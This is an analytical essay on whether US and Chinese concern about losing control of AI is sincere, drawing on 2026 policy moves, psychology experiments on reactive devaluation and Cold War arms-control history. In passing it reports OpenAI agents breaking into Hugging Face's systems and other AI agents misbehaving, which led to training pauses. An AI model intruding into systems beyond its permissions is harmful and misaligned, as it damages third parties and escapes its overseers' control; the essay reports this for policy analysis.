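A company's decision to pause is poor evidence of what the American government believes. The Center for AI Safety reports that during Xi's visit, Trump told his followers he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that this was China's position too. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, writes that Trump still intended to outpace China after the summit.

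Less than a week after the summit, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. The government gave up nothing by signing, and an administration with no fear of AI might well have wanted such a document after a summer of break-ins, if only to calm voters. China has a similar arrangement, in which 17 companies have made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance, according to China Daily. Americans have about as much reason to rely on those commitments as Chinese analysts have to rely on the accord.

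The United States has no binding federal regime for frontier AI. The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* explains that the best-known federal guide to managing AI risks, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary. In February 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* listed what was missing, including safety standards for frontier models, cybersecurity rules for the laboratories that build them, and any requirement to test systems designed by other AI systems.

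The same essay also gives a reason not to treat the absence of rules as proof of indifference. Its author thinks AI research by AI could lead to superintelligence within a couple of years, but he opposes standards for now because he doubts that policymakers could design good ones. Officials who share that view could be worried about AI and still leave the companies alone. This is a generous reading of Trump, given his public contempt for guardrails, but it may fit some of the people who work for him.

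Several states have been more willing to impose binding rules on companies. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law that creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models and another that sets up a registry of AI auditors. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), he proposed on 18 November 2026 that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training, and be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. Under the proposal, the state could also cap the use of AI to build its successors. New York's RAISE Act, which covers frontier developers, takes effect in January 2027, according to WXXI News.

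California's proposals are good evidence of concern because the burden would fall on the state's own companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and California has no rivalry with China. But they are only proposals, and a governor can please voters by announcing measures that the legislature later weakens. They are also not evidence of the White House's motives. Beijing might still care more about California's proposals than about Washington's accord, since a state limit on self-improving AI would bind the leading American laboratories whatever the president thought of it.

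### The two records compared

| Act | Who bore the cost | Did concern and advantage diverge? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| China delays chatbots, 2023 | Chinese AI companies | Yes, and control won | Beijing will slow its own industry, here mainly over content |
| China bans virtual partners for minors | Companies that sell AI companions | Yes, and concern won | Real worry about children, not about runaway AI |
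| China publishes Framework 3.0 | Almost nobody | No | Officials understand loss of control, but not what they would give up to prevent it |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models and publishes the results | A state-backed laboratory | Partly | Concern among scientists, with some official support |
| China permits open release of its best models | Anyone whom misuse harms | Yes, and advantage won | Beijing has so far ranked the spread of its AI above the risk of misuse |
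| OpenAI pauses training and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Yes against its rivals, no if it feared lawsuits | A company will lose time after accidents |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge | People who relied on the pledge | Yes, and advantage won | Its restraint depends on having a lead |
| Trump and six companies sign the accord | Almost nobody | No | Little about the government's beliefs |
| California passes audit laws and proposes shutdown powers | The state's AI companies | Yes, and concern is ahead so far | Worry in one state, not in the White House |

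Neither national government has yet made its leading companies give up much to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Beijing has imposed real burdens to control political content and protect children, and American companies have accepted some after their own AI agents misbehaved. An analyst in either capital could pick rows from the table that make the other side look cynical and their own responsible.

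Beijing was better able to act than Washington, because its regulators already decide which chatbots may launch and can inspect how companies trained them. They could apply those powers to self-improving models without a new law. They apparently haven't, which is some evidence that loss of control is still a low priority for Beijing. Washington lacks such powers and would need Congress to act, which partly excuses its inaction. But the White House did less than Beijing in 2026 even though it had more reason to act, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American, as were the models that most alarmed officials in both countries.

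## Experiments on how a rival's motives are judged

Analysts who compare the two countries' records can unknowingly single out the rival's worst conduct. Psychologists have studied this habit by showing people the same proposal attributed to different sources. If opinions change with the source, some of the suspicion comes from who made the proposal, not its content.

### The same plan under different names

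In 1986 Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked American passers-by about a nuclear disarmament plan. The United States and the Soviet Union would halve their long-range weapons at once, then keep cutting until none remained early in the next century. The researchers told some people that President Reagan had proposed the plan, others that neutral policy analysts had, and others that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had. According to Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, 90% liked it as Reagan's plan, 80% as the analysts' and 44% as Gorbachev's. Compared with the analysts' figure, Reagan's name raised support by 10 points and Gorbachev's lowered it by 36, so distrust of the rival mattered much more than loyalty to the president.

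Gorbachev had in fact proposed it, calling on 15 January 1986 for nuclear disarmament by the year 2000. The United States was then building a new generation of more accurate long-range missiles, as von Hippel (2026) points out in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*. An American who knew this could reasonably suspect that Moscow wanted to escape a contest it was losing. Americans now have the same suspicion about Chinese proposals on AI.

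Ross called the effect reactive devaluation, meaning that people value an offer less because their opponent made it. This isn't always a mistake. A passer-by who knows little about missiles can sensibly treat the proposer's name as a clue, since Gorbachev was unlikely to propose something that would hurt his own country.

That explanation works less well for people who know the subject. Ross also described a dispute at Stanford, where students wanted the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa. The students compared two compromise plans and tended to rate whichever one they thought the university was offering as the smaller concession. They could read the terms of both plans, so they had less need to judge a plan's value by who offered it.

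Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, repeated the test with people living through the conflict. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when they believed the Palestinians had written it. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when the researchers credited it to the other side.

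Reactions to a proposal also differed among people on the same side. When Maoz and colleagues attributed a proposal to Israel's dovish government, Jewish hawks, who favoured a harder line, thought it relatively bad for their own people and good for the Palestinians, while Jewish doves did not. The hawks apparently distrusted their own government much as they distrusted the Palestinians. Similarly, some Americans are as suspicious of a safety proposal from Anthropic as others are of one from Beijing.

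In a later experiment by Maoz, *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Israeli Jews rated an Israeli concession differently depending on whether they read that the Palestinians had accepted or rejected it. A government that celebrates an AI agreement too loudly may therefore make the agreement harder for the other government to defend at home.

Beijing's reply to Amodei's September essay and the American attack on Bernie Sanders's panel with Chinese scientists both look like reactive devaluation, but each has another possible explanation. Amodei's essay also demanded tighter chip controls, and the panel's critic ran a Meta-funded group. The 1986 survey is stronger evidence because only the name attached to the proposal changed.

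### How people read a costly act

Signalling theory suggests that costly signals should persuade people where words do not. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) tested this with two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The people most likely to change their minds about Iran were those who had needed the least reassurance, so the costly signals widened disagreement among Americans when they should have narrowed it.

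A concession can end up persuading only people who already trusted the country that made it, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose one American thinks there is a 70% chance that Beijing is sincerely worried about AI, and another thinks 20%. Beijing then does something that a sincere government is six times as likely to do as a strategic one. If both Americans accept that ratio, their estimates rise to 93% and 60%, and the gap between them narrows from 50 points to 33. If the second American instead decides that a strategic government was just as likely to do it, that estimate stays at 20% and the gap grows to 73 points.

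People seem to accept hostile acts as evidence of a rival's motives more readily than friendly ones. In an experiment that Kim describes in *Quick on the Draw* (2022), Americans took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as credible evidence of aggression, but did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. If Chinese and American officials share this tendency, one new chip rule or one smuggling case could outweigh several friendly gestures. Such caution can be reasonable, because trusting an aggressor may be worse than offending a state that meant no harm.

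A leader's reputation matters too. In spring 2021, researchers asked nearly 4,600 American adults to imagine a confrontation with Russia in the Arctic in 2027. Some read that the fictional Russian leader was a hawk, and others read that he was a dove. He closed either one of his Arctic bases or most of them, and respondents said whether the American president should close some bases in return. The United States started with nine bases and Russia with seven in one version, and the numbers were reversed in the other.

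| Stronger side at the start | Russian bases closed | Average support for closing American bases | Extra support if the Russian leader was a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 of 7 | 37% | 16 points |
| United States | 5 of 7 | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia | 1 of 9 | 18% | About 3 points, too few to rule out chance |
| Russia | 7 of 9 | 44% | 6 points |

Larger concessions won more support, which is some evidence for signalling theory and against reading the Iran experiments to mean that acts requiring sacrifice never work on average. But respondents were about 30 points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace than that the hawk did, and a large concession barely narrowed that gap.

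A Chinese official would see Amodei as a hawk because he supports chip controls. The Arctic results suggest that the official would doubt a slowdown proposal from Amodei more than one from an American scientist with no such record, even if Amodei offered more.

The third row of the table matters most for the AI dispute. When Russia was stronger and closed only one base, Americans were still far more likely to think the dove sincere, but hardly more likely to want to follow his example. They did not want to remain the weaker side. A Chinese official who believed every American warning about runaway AI could respond the same way while China trails, and so could Americans who think they are about to lose their lead.

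### Dulles and the bad-faith model

Some people go beyond scepticism and hold a fixed belief that the rival is hostile, so they interpret even its conciliatory acts as tricks or signs of weakness. Political scientists call this a bad-faith model. The best-known case is John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, whom Ole Holsti studied in the early 1960s.

Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, started from the idea that officials act on their image of a situation, whether or not it is accurate. He asked how a person's whole view of the world, or belief system, shapes their image of one particular country. He rated Dulles's public statements for what they implied about the Soviet Union's hostility, strength, success, and overall goodness or badness.

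How hostile Dulles thought the Soviet Union was varied, but his overall opinion of it remained negative. When he thought Moscow was behaving less aggressively, he tended to conclude that it was weak or that its policies had failed. When the Soviet Union announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles told reporters that he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs.

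In terms of the earlier Bayesian example, someone with a bad-faith model thinks a sincere government and a strategic one are equally likely to perform any friendly act, so a 30% estimate that a government is sincere stays at 30% however many concessions it makes. But if someone who is merely very suspicious starts at 5% and sees an act that a sincere government is six times as likely to perform as a strategic one, the estimate rises to 24%, and a second, independent act of the same strength raises it to 65%.

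An outsider can distinguish a bad-faith model from suspicion that responds to evidence by asking in advance which acts would count against the suspicion. McGuire comes close to a bad-faith model, but he has made at least one prediction about Beijing that could prove wrong. The Global Times experts interpreted both sides of the American argument over a slowdown as containment, which makes their view harder to disprove.

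Even Dulles may have been less rigid than his public statements suggest. Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, found that Dulles and President Eisenhower changed their perceptions of the Soviet Union, but not until 1956, after three years of change since Stalin's death. Holsti's method could easily have missed some of that, because Dulles needed Congress and the allies to keep paying for defence and so had good reason to sound harsher in public than he felt.

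Dulles developed his bad-faith model of the Soviet Union over time. According to American Heritage's *Which Way America*, he hoped during the war that Washington and Moscow would cooperate after it, and he became suspicious largely after the Yalta conference of 1945, when those hopes collapsed. Militant anti-Communists even accused him of underestimating the Soviet threat. A belief that later resists all evidence may therefore have begun as a fair reading of some evidence. Similarly, Chinese distrust of American motives grew out of real chip restrictions, and American distrust grew partly out of real Chinese hacking.

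### What leaders and intelligence services look at

Two parts of one government can also reach different conclusions about a rival because they look at different evidence. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo used archives to compare how British officials judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting the other side in person. Intelligence services concentrated on military capabilities, which they had the staff and methods to count. Neither relied mainly on the other side's costly actions, the evidence emphasized in signalling theory.

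If that pattern holds, Trump would judge Beijing's sincerity largely by his impression of Xi, while his agencies would count chips and test Chinese models. Both kinds of information are useful, but neither is strong evidence of whether Chinese officials fear losing control of AI. A charming leader may be insincere, and researchers at a laboratory that is eight months behind may or may not be afraid.

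Evidence of whether a rival's safety talk is sincere, such as whether Chinese regulators ever stopped a launch over deceptive behaviour, is undramatic and hard to count. It would probably reach an American president late, if at all. A Chinese leader would have the same problem judging whether an American company had really given something up when it paused training.

### Why a measured lead does not reassure Americans

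Qian thinks that Americans who want to stay ahead of China before they slow down mostly don't feel safer when tests show that they are ahead. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what AI models can do, Chinese models remain well behind American ones, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or about to win. Some worry that the tests miss something, or that China has a hidden advantage that will soon speed up its progress.

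She calls the arguments behind this anxiety the "but China" bundle. Three concern AI's inputs (talent, electricity and data), and three concern its outputs (commercial use, the spread of open-weight models, and adoption across the economy). She thinks many of them come from mistaking Beijing's stated ambitions for achievements, or from treating a few striking examples as typical.

Several well-known researchers have returned from the United States to lead work at Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI and Tencent. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of what American ones do, and their researchers have less computing power for trying out ideas.

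China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power can't make up for a shortage of chips. Beijing treats data as a strategic asset, but Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so laboratories in both countries begin training on much the same, mostly Western, web content. Leading companies are also shifting computing power to later stages of training, which need specialised data that China's suppliers are only beginning to produce.

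Qian's figures make a strong case that none of these advantages is likely to turn an American delay of a year or so into a Chinese lead while China is short of chips. Her claim that the anxiety is more about psychology than capabilities is weaker, because an American could accept all her figures and still worry that smuggled chips or distillation would close a gap of several months. Her conversations in Washington are also limited evidence of how Americans think, since people who favour chip controls are easy to find there.

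If she is right, the effect on judgements of sincerity could be large. Americans who wrongly believe they are losing would be like the Arctic respondents whose country had fewer bases. They might accept that a Chinese warning was honest and still see no reason to act on it.

### From survey panels to negotiators

Passers-by and paid survey respondents have a few minutes to think and no responsibility for the result, while negotiators can ask questions, consult engineers and come back the following month. In the Arctic experiments, respondents who resembled political elites in age, education, income and interest in politics reacted much like everyone else. But real officials also have secret intelligence and firm opinions about particular leaders, which could weaken or strengthen the effect of a name.

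These experiments questioned Americans and Israelis, so they are only indirect evidence about how Chinese officials judge American warnings. Ordinary opinion polls are a poor substitute, because a person can dislike a country and still believe its scientists are afraid of AI. Researchers could easily adapt the 1986 survey. They could describe a plan for both countries to inspect each other's largest training runs, and tell respondents in each country that it came from Trump, from Xi or from a group of neutral scientists. The difference between the answers would measure how much of the suspicion depends on who is said to have proposed the plan.

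A large difference would still not prove the suspicion wrong. A British official who distrusted Hitler in 1938 only because he disliked Germans would have been right, but his colleagues could have learned nothing about Hitler from his distrust, because he would have distrusted any German leader. Agreement among American officials that Beijing is insincere, or among Chinese officials that Washington is, counts as evidence only if some of them would have said otherwise had the rival behaved differently.

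## Cold War suspicions that archives could later check

Officials who suspected that a Cold War rival's arms-control proposal was a cover for something else usually couldn't find out whether they were right until secret papers were released decades later. Historians can now check several of those suspicions. The four cases below are famous and well documented, not a random sample, so they can't show how often such suspicions are right, but they are more useful for showing which evidence at the time pointed towards the truth.

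### The Baruch Plan, 1946

On 14 June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch offered the United Nations a plan to put atomic energy under international control. Countries that broke the rules would face "immediate and certain" punishment, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to prevent it, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy. The United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, each only after the matching part of the control system was in place, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains.

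Moscow suspected that the plan would preserve the American monopoly. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing its order, so that every country would ban the possession, production and use of atomic weapons before governments considered how to check compliance. The Soviets argued that talks could not be fair while Washington could use its monopoly to coerce everyone else. In October the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the UN General Assembly that the plan was a device for keeping that monopoly.

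Cables between Molotov and Stalin, which the historian Sergey Radchenko obtained from Stalin's files, show that the Soviet call for inspectors was at least partly an answer to criticism. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes a letter of 12 October in which Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientist in the Soviet delegation, warned that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose inspection altogether. On 7 November Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking them on this point, and proposed calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Stalin approved two days later, asking only that inspection of atomic energy stay separate from inspection of other arms.

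In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin launched a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko had no doubt that Stalin would have kept building it, and added that Stalin knew Truman would keep the American bombs.

The Soviets were right to be suspicious of the plan's terms, which would have left the United States with its bombs for an unknown number of years while the Soviet Union stopped work on its first. Soviet cables can't show whether Baruch intended that. An earlier American draft had relied on openness and cooperation with Moscow instead of punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. But if Gromyko was right about Stalin, Moscow would have refused even a much fairer plan, so its complaint about the terms, though reasonable, was not the reason for the refusal.

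A careful reader in 1946 could have seen much of this by comparing the order of steps in the two proposals, since each government wanted the other to give up its advantage first. The reader could not have seen the Soviet bomb programme, but a Soviet offer to admit inspectors before the Americans disarmed would have been good evidence that Moscow was prepared to stop it. Similarly, it is worth asking whether Beijing would accept American AI proposals if Washington changed the terms that Beijing calls unfair.

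### The test ban and China's bomb, 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground tests because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused all inspections and withdrew the two or three he had offered, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. All three countries had already tested many bombs, but China had tested none, and a country's first bomb is much easier to test above ground.

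Beijing attacked the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty before negotiators had initialled it. On 22 July its official news agency accused Washington of exploiting the quarrel between China and the Soviet Union to win Soviet help in stopping the Chinese bomb, the New Zealand Press Association reported. In August Peking Radio accused Washington and Moscow of collusion. A State Department spokesman replied that the treaty was "international co-operation for peace and not collusion against anyone", according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. In October 1964 the Chinese government said it had long ago called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world", in a statement reproduced by Fordham University.

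American records now show that holding back China was one of President Kennedy's main purposes in seeking a nuclear test ban. Notes taken when he spoke to senior officials on 22 January 1963 differ on what he said. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) quotes one version in which he said that the "primary purpose" of the negotiations was to "halt or delay" a Chinese atomic capability. In the U.S. State Department's *Notes on Remarks of President Kennedy, January 22*, he says only that a ban "might produce pressure" against it. The department's *Notes on Remarks of President Kennedy Prepared by a "CIA Rapporteur"* include a further reason, that a successful treaty would inhibit the Russians from starting a nuclear war. Kennedy apparently wanted the treaty both to reduce a shared danger and to hold back a rival, and a listener could easily have remembered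 only one of these aims.

Kennedy's officials were also discussing force. The day after the talk, the veteran diplomat Averell Harriman wrote to Kennedy that with Moscow's agreement "together we could compel China to stop nuclear development", if necessary by threatening to destroy the facilities. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders options that included blockade, sabotage, air attack and a tactical nuclear weapon, though they thought open military force unrealistic. In his diary for 21 June, Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded talk of an "accidental drop" on China's nuclear sites. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) notes that the State Department omitted that passage from its published documents.

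Kennedy then told Harriman, who was negotiating the treaty in Moscow in July, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said a China with the bomb would become "more restrained". But he too seems to have wanted to use the treaty against Beijing. Harriman, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, guessed that Khrushchev wanted nearly every country to sign so that China would be alone in refusing.

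On 31 July, the day the Chinese government issued its formal statement against the treaty, the Pentagon official William Bundy secretly asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to bomb China's nuclear facilities with conventional weapons. About two weeks later, the State Department denied collusion, though its spokesman may not have known about Harriman's instructions or the bombing study. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with the son of Taiwan's leader, but doubted that 300 to 500 men could reach such distant targets by air. Neither Kennedy nor his successor, Lyndon Johnson, ordered an attack, and China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964.

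Beijing was therefore partly right. Washington did hope to use the treaty against the Chinese bomb, and it sought Soviet help in stopping the bomb by other means, but Khrushchev refused. "Fraud" was too strong a word, since the treaty did what it promised, and the three governments stopped testing in the open air. The test ban is a real example for Chinese strategists who, as McGuire says, see arms control as a struggle between powers.

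The best evidence available in 1963 was what Americans were saying to one another in public. At a press conference on 1 August, Kennedy called the prospect of a nuclear China "menacing" and said, "We would like to take some steps now which would lessen that prospect." In the autumn Stewart Alsop, a columnist with good contacts in the White House, wrote that the president's inner circle had agreed in principle to stop China from getting the bomb by whatever means. A Chinese analyst would have learned more from the American press than from the State Department's denial, but would also have overestimated the danger, because Kennedy's officials were still arguing about what to do. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was telling colleagues that a Chinese bomb would not change the real balance of power in Asia.

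China made its own proposal on 31 July, for a conference of all heads of government to prohibit nuclear weapons completely. Under the text published in Peking Review (1963), no country would use, export, import, manufacture or test them. China was then about fifteen months from its first test. Like Gromyko's plan in 1946, the proposal asked the powers that already had bombs to give them up, which they were almost certain not to do. Beijing could make the proposal without slowing its own programme, so Americans had good reason to doubt that it was serious.

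### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed on 10 April 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no system of inspections. Moscow broke it on a huge scale for about twenty years. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote in *Biohazard* that Biopreparat, an organisation with a civilian cover, ran research, testing and production at more than forty sites. Soviet internal papers and Western visits support his main claim, though defectors sometimes exaggerate.

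Americans began to suspect that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention after anthrax killed people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. The victims lived downwind of a military biological facility, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. According to the National Security Archive, the Reagan administration made Sverdlovsk a major part of its case against Moscow in the 1980s, together with a claim that Soviet allies in Southeast Asia were spraying a poison called "yellow rain". Many scientists came to think the supposed poison was bee droppings. The administration was right about the Soviet biological weapons programme, but some of its evidence was probably worthless, and people who knew the yellow rain claim was weak had reason to doubt the rest.

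The secret became much harder to keep in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. Documents published in Hoffman (2010), *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, show that in January 1990 the Foreign Ministry drafted a modest proposal to tell the West that Moscow was investigating Sverdlovsk and to exchange some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said about never having biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry gave way the next day.

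The American and British ambassadors protested in May. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw military industry for the Communist Party's leadership, sent Gorbachev such a selective account of the programme that Hoffman concludes officials were lying even to their own president. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." According to a University of Maryland presentation (2013), when Alibek delivered a written denial to Viktor Karpov, the deputy foreign minister, Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true."

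Soviet diplomats were repeating a lie that the armed forces wanted to protect, and at least one of the diplomats knew it was false. An American in 1990 could have got on well with them and still learned nothing about the laboratories. Officials from Beijing or Washington who attend talks on AI safety may likewise not know, or may not be free to say, what their military and security services are doing.

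The evidence that correctly pointed to a Soviet biological weapons programme was an outbreak next to a military laboratory, ten years of refusal to let outsiders investigate, and finally a witness from inside. American and British experts first visited the Soviet laboratories in January 1991. Their hosts were still hiding the programme, but the visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived. Russian officials admitted the programme under Boris Yeltsin in the 1990s, but Russia later went back to denying it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

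### Gorbachev's test moratorium, 1985 to 1987

In July 1985 Gorbachev, who had been in power for four months, announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused and called the offer propaganda.

The administration had grounds for this suspicion. It said that Moscow had just completed its own tests and could wait, while the United States still had new warheads to develop. An earlier pause had ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union, after nearly three years without tests, suddenly began a large series that it must have been preparing for some time. Washington also doubted that anyone could verify from a distance that small underground tests had stopped.

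A private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, then made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and in July 1986 American scientists set up seismometers in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk. Seismometers that close can detect explosions much too small for distant stations to distinguish from background noise. The Americans could also measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves. This mattered because the Reagan administration had accused Moscow of testing bombs larger than a 1974 treaty allowed. Rock that carries waves well makes an explosion look bigger from far away, so an analyst who assumed the Kazakh rock behaved like the rock in Nevada would overestimate the size of Soviet tests.

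Moscow let the Americans run their instruments during its testing pause, but when it resumed testing in February 1987, it made them turn the instruments off during the explosions. By then the pause had lasted more than eighteen months, during which the United States had carried out more than twenty tests.

Gorbachev certainly wanted publicity from his moratorium on nuclear testing, but that was only part of his motive. The moratorium embarrassed Reagan in front of Western voters, and Moscow gave up less by pausing if its testers had recently finished a series. But a government interested only in publicity could have resumed testing after a few months and blamed Washington, and it had no need to let foreign scientists near a test site. Memoirs and records published since the Cold War describe pressure from the Soviet military to resume testing, which Gorbachev resisted for a time. His later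 conduct also fits a real wish for limits. In December 1987 he signed a treaty that let American inspectors into Soviet missile bases, and in 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

In the same years, Soviet officials were hiding Biopreparat, their biological weapons program. An American who made a single judgement in 1986 about Moscow's sincerity on arms control would have been wrong either way, because Moscow was cheating on biological weapons but not on nuclear tests. Washington eventually treated the subjects separately. It learned about Biopreparat from the defector Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and still signed a major nuclear arms treaty with Gorbachev in 1991, because inspectors could check the missiles. A single judgement of Beijing's sincerity on AI may also be too broad, since Chinese officials could be honest about their fear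 of AI-assisted hacking and dishonest about their military's use of AI.

### Access and declarations

| Case | The suspicion | How far it was right | Best evidence available at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Moscow: international control would preserve the American monopoly | Right about the terms, but Stalin would probably have refused better ones | The order of steps in the two proposals |
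| Test ban | Beijing: the treaty was a fraud to keep the bomb from China | Half right, since Kennedy had that aim but others too | Kennedy's public remarks and the American press |
| Biological weapons | Washington: Moscow was breaking the treaty | Right, though some of the evidence was bad | The Sverdlovsk outbreak, refused access, then a defector |
| Test moratorium | Washington: the pause was propaganda | Mostly wrong, though publicity was one motive | The length of the pause and the American seismometers |

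Official statements were the least useful evidence in all four cases. The State Department's firm denial of collusion in 1963 and Shevardnadze's firm denial in 1990 both misled the people who heard them. Even limited access was more useful. The seismometers made it harder to dismiss the moratorium, and guided tours of Soviet laboratories strengthened the suspicion they were meant to remove.

The value of access depends on visitors knowing what to look for. Seismologists near Semipalatinsk had a clear question and could answer it with their instruments. The experts who toured Biopreparat saw equipment that could also make vaccines, so they could become more suspicious without being able to prove much. The ban's wording also mattered. American scientists could say whether the Soviet Union had set off a bomb because everyone agreed on what a nuclear test was.

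Refusing access is weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems. Khrushchev refused inspections in the 1963 test ban talks, largely because he feared spying, and the resulting treaty held without them. Soviet officials kept foreigners away from Sverdlovsk because they had something to hide, but from outside the two refusals looked much alike. Chinese experts who worry that AI inspectors would collect intelligence could sincerely share Khrushchev's fear.

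### Where the analogy with AI fails

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and, in the open air, leaves radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away, but training an AI model does neither. Satellite images can show a data centre and its power supply, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, much less whether the model deceives its developers. Governments could verify AI commitments in other ways, but would need more cooperation from the inspected country than seismologists did.

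Nuclear programmes were also hard to judge from afar until a bomb went off. Despite having spy planes and satellites over China in the early 1960s, American analysts mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor and expected China's first bomb to use plutonium. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) reports that Seaborg told the cabinet four days after the test that the bomb had "to our surprise" apparently contained uranium. The test had corrected years of mistaken analysis. No comparable event shows foreign governments how far an AI programme has got, and a company can use a powerful model privately for months after finishing it.

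Biological weapons are a closer parallel. Laboratories that work on dangerous germs can make vaccines or weapons, as data centres can serve hospitals or armies, and outsiders struggle to tell which. The parallel is uncomfortable because biological weapons are also the case in which a government cheated for longest. One important difference is that the Soviet Union had promised not to make germ weapons, so Pasechnik's evidence proved a violation. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on any limit to the AI systems their companies may build, so a defector from an AI laboratory in either country could reveal alarming work without proving that anyone had broken a promise.

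AI is easier to observe in a few respects. Anyone can download China's best open-weight models and test them, which nobody could do with a Soviet warhead. Engineers publish papers and change employers, and accidents can affect other people's systems. Hugging Face noticed the OpenAI agents in its systems and the public knew within weeks, while the families of the people who died in Sverdlovsk waited more than a decade for the truth.

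The other difference is time, since Cold War records can take decades to open and officials deciding how to answer a warning about AI will probably have days at most. The director of the American arms-control agency told an interviewer in 1964 that Kennedy had been willing to act against China's bomb, "if necessary physically", but the government kept the interview secret until 1994. Beijing has opened much less of its own record from those years. Much of the evidence historians would need to judge decisions about AI warnings is also in private companies' internal messages, which no government has to declassify and which the companies may not keep.

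## Commitments that would be hard to fake

On 1 December 2026, about two weeks after Washington tightened its rules on renting American chips abroad, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China". But he also insisted on a favourable balance of power in Asia, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Colby may well have meant the reassurance, though an official who did want to hold China back would have offered it too. Trump's announcement in Shenzhen was not much harder to make. He told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" on AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

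Before a warning arrives, officials need to have seen the other government do things it would have avoided if it weren't worried. Several steps now under discussion could provide that evidence, though the easiest to agree on would provide the least.

### The incident channel

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents but published no design for it. In November Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, was still asking whether the text defined an "incident" and "who sits at each end", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

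Soon after the May summit, Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, had proposed a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. Their paper, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, defines an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The State Department and the US government's AI testing centre could run the American end, and the Foreign Ministry and the internet regulator the Chinese end. The channel would be voluntary and carry only technical facts, and neither side would use it to assign blame. It would be faster than the existing defence telephone link, which needs 48 hours' notice for a call.

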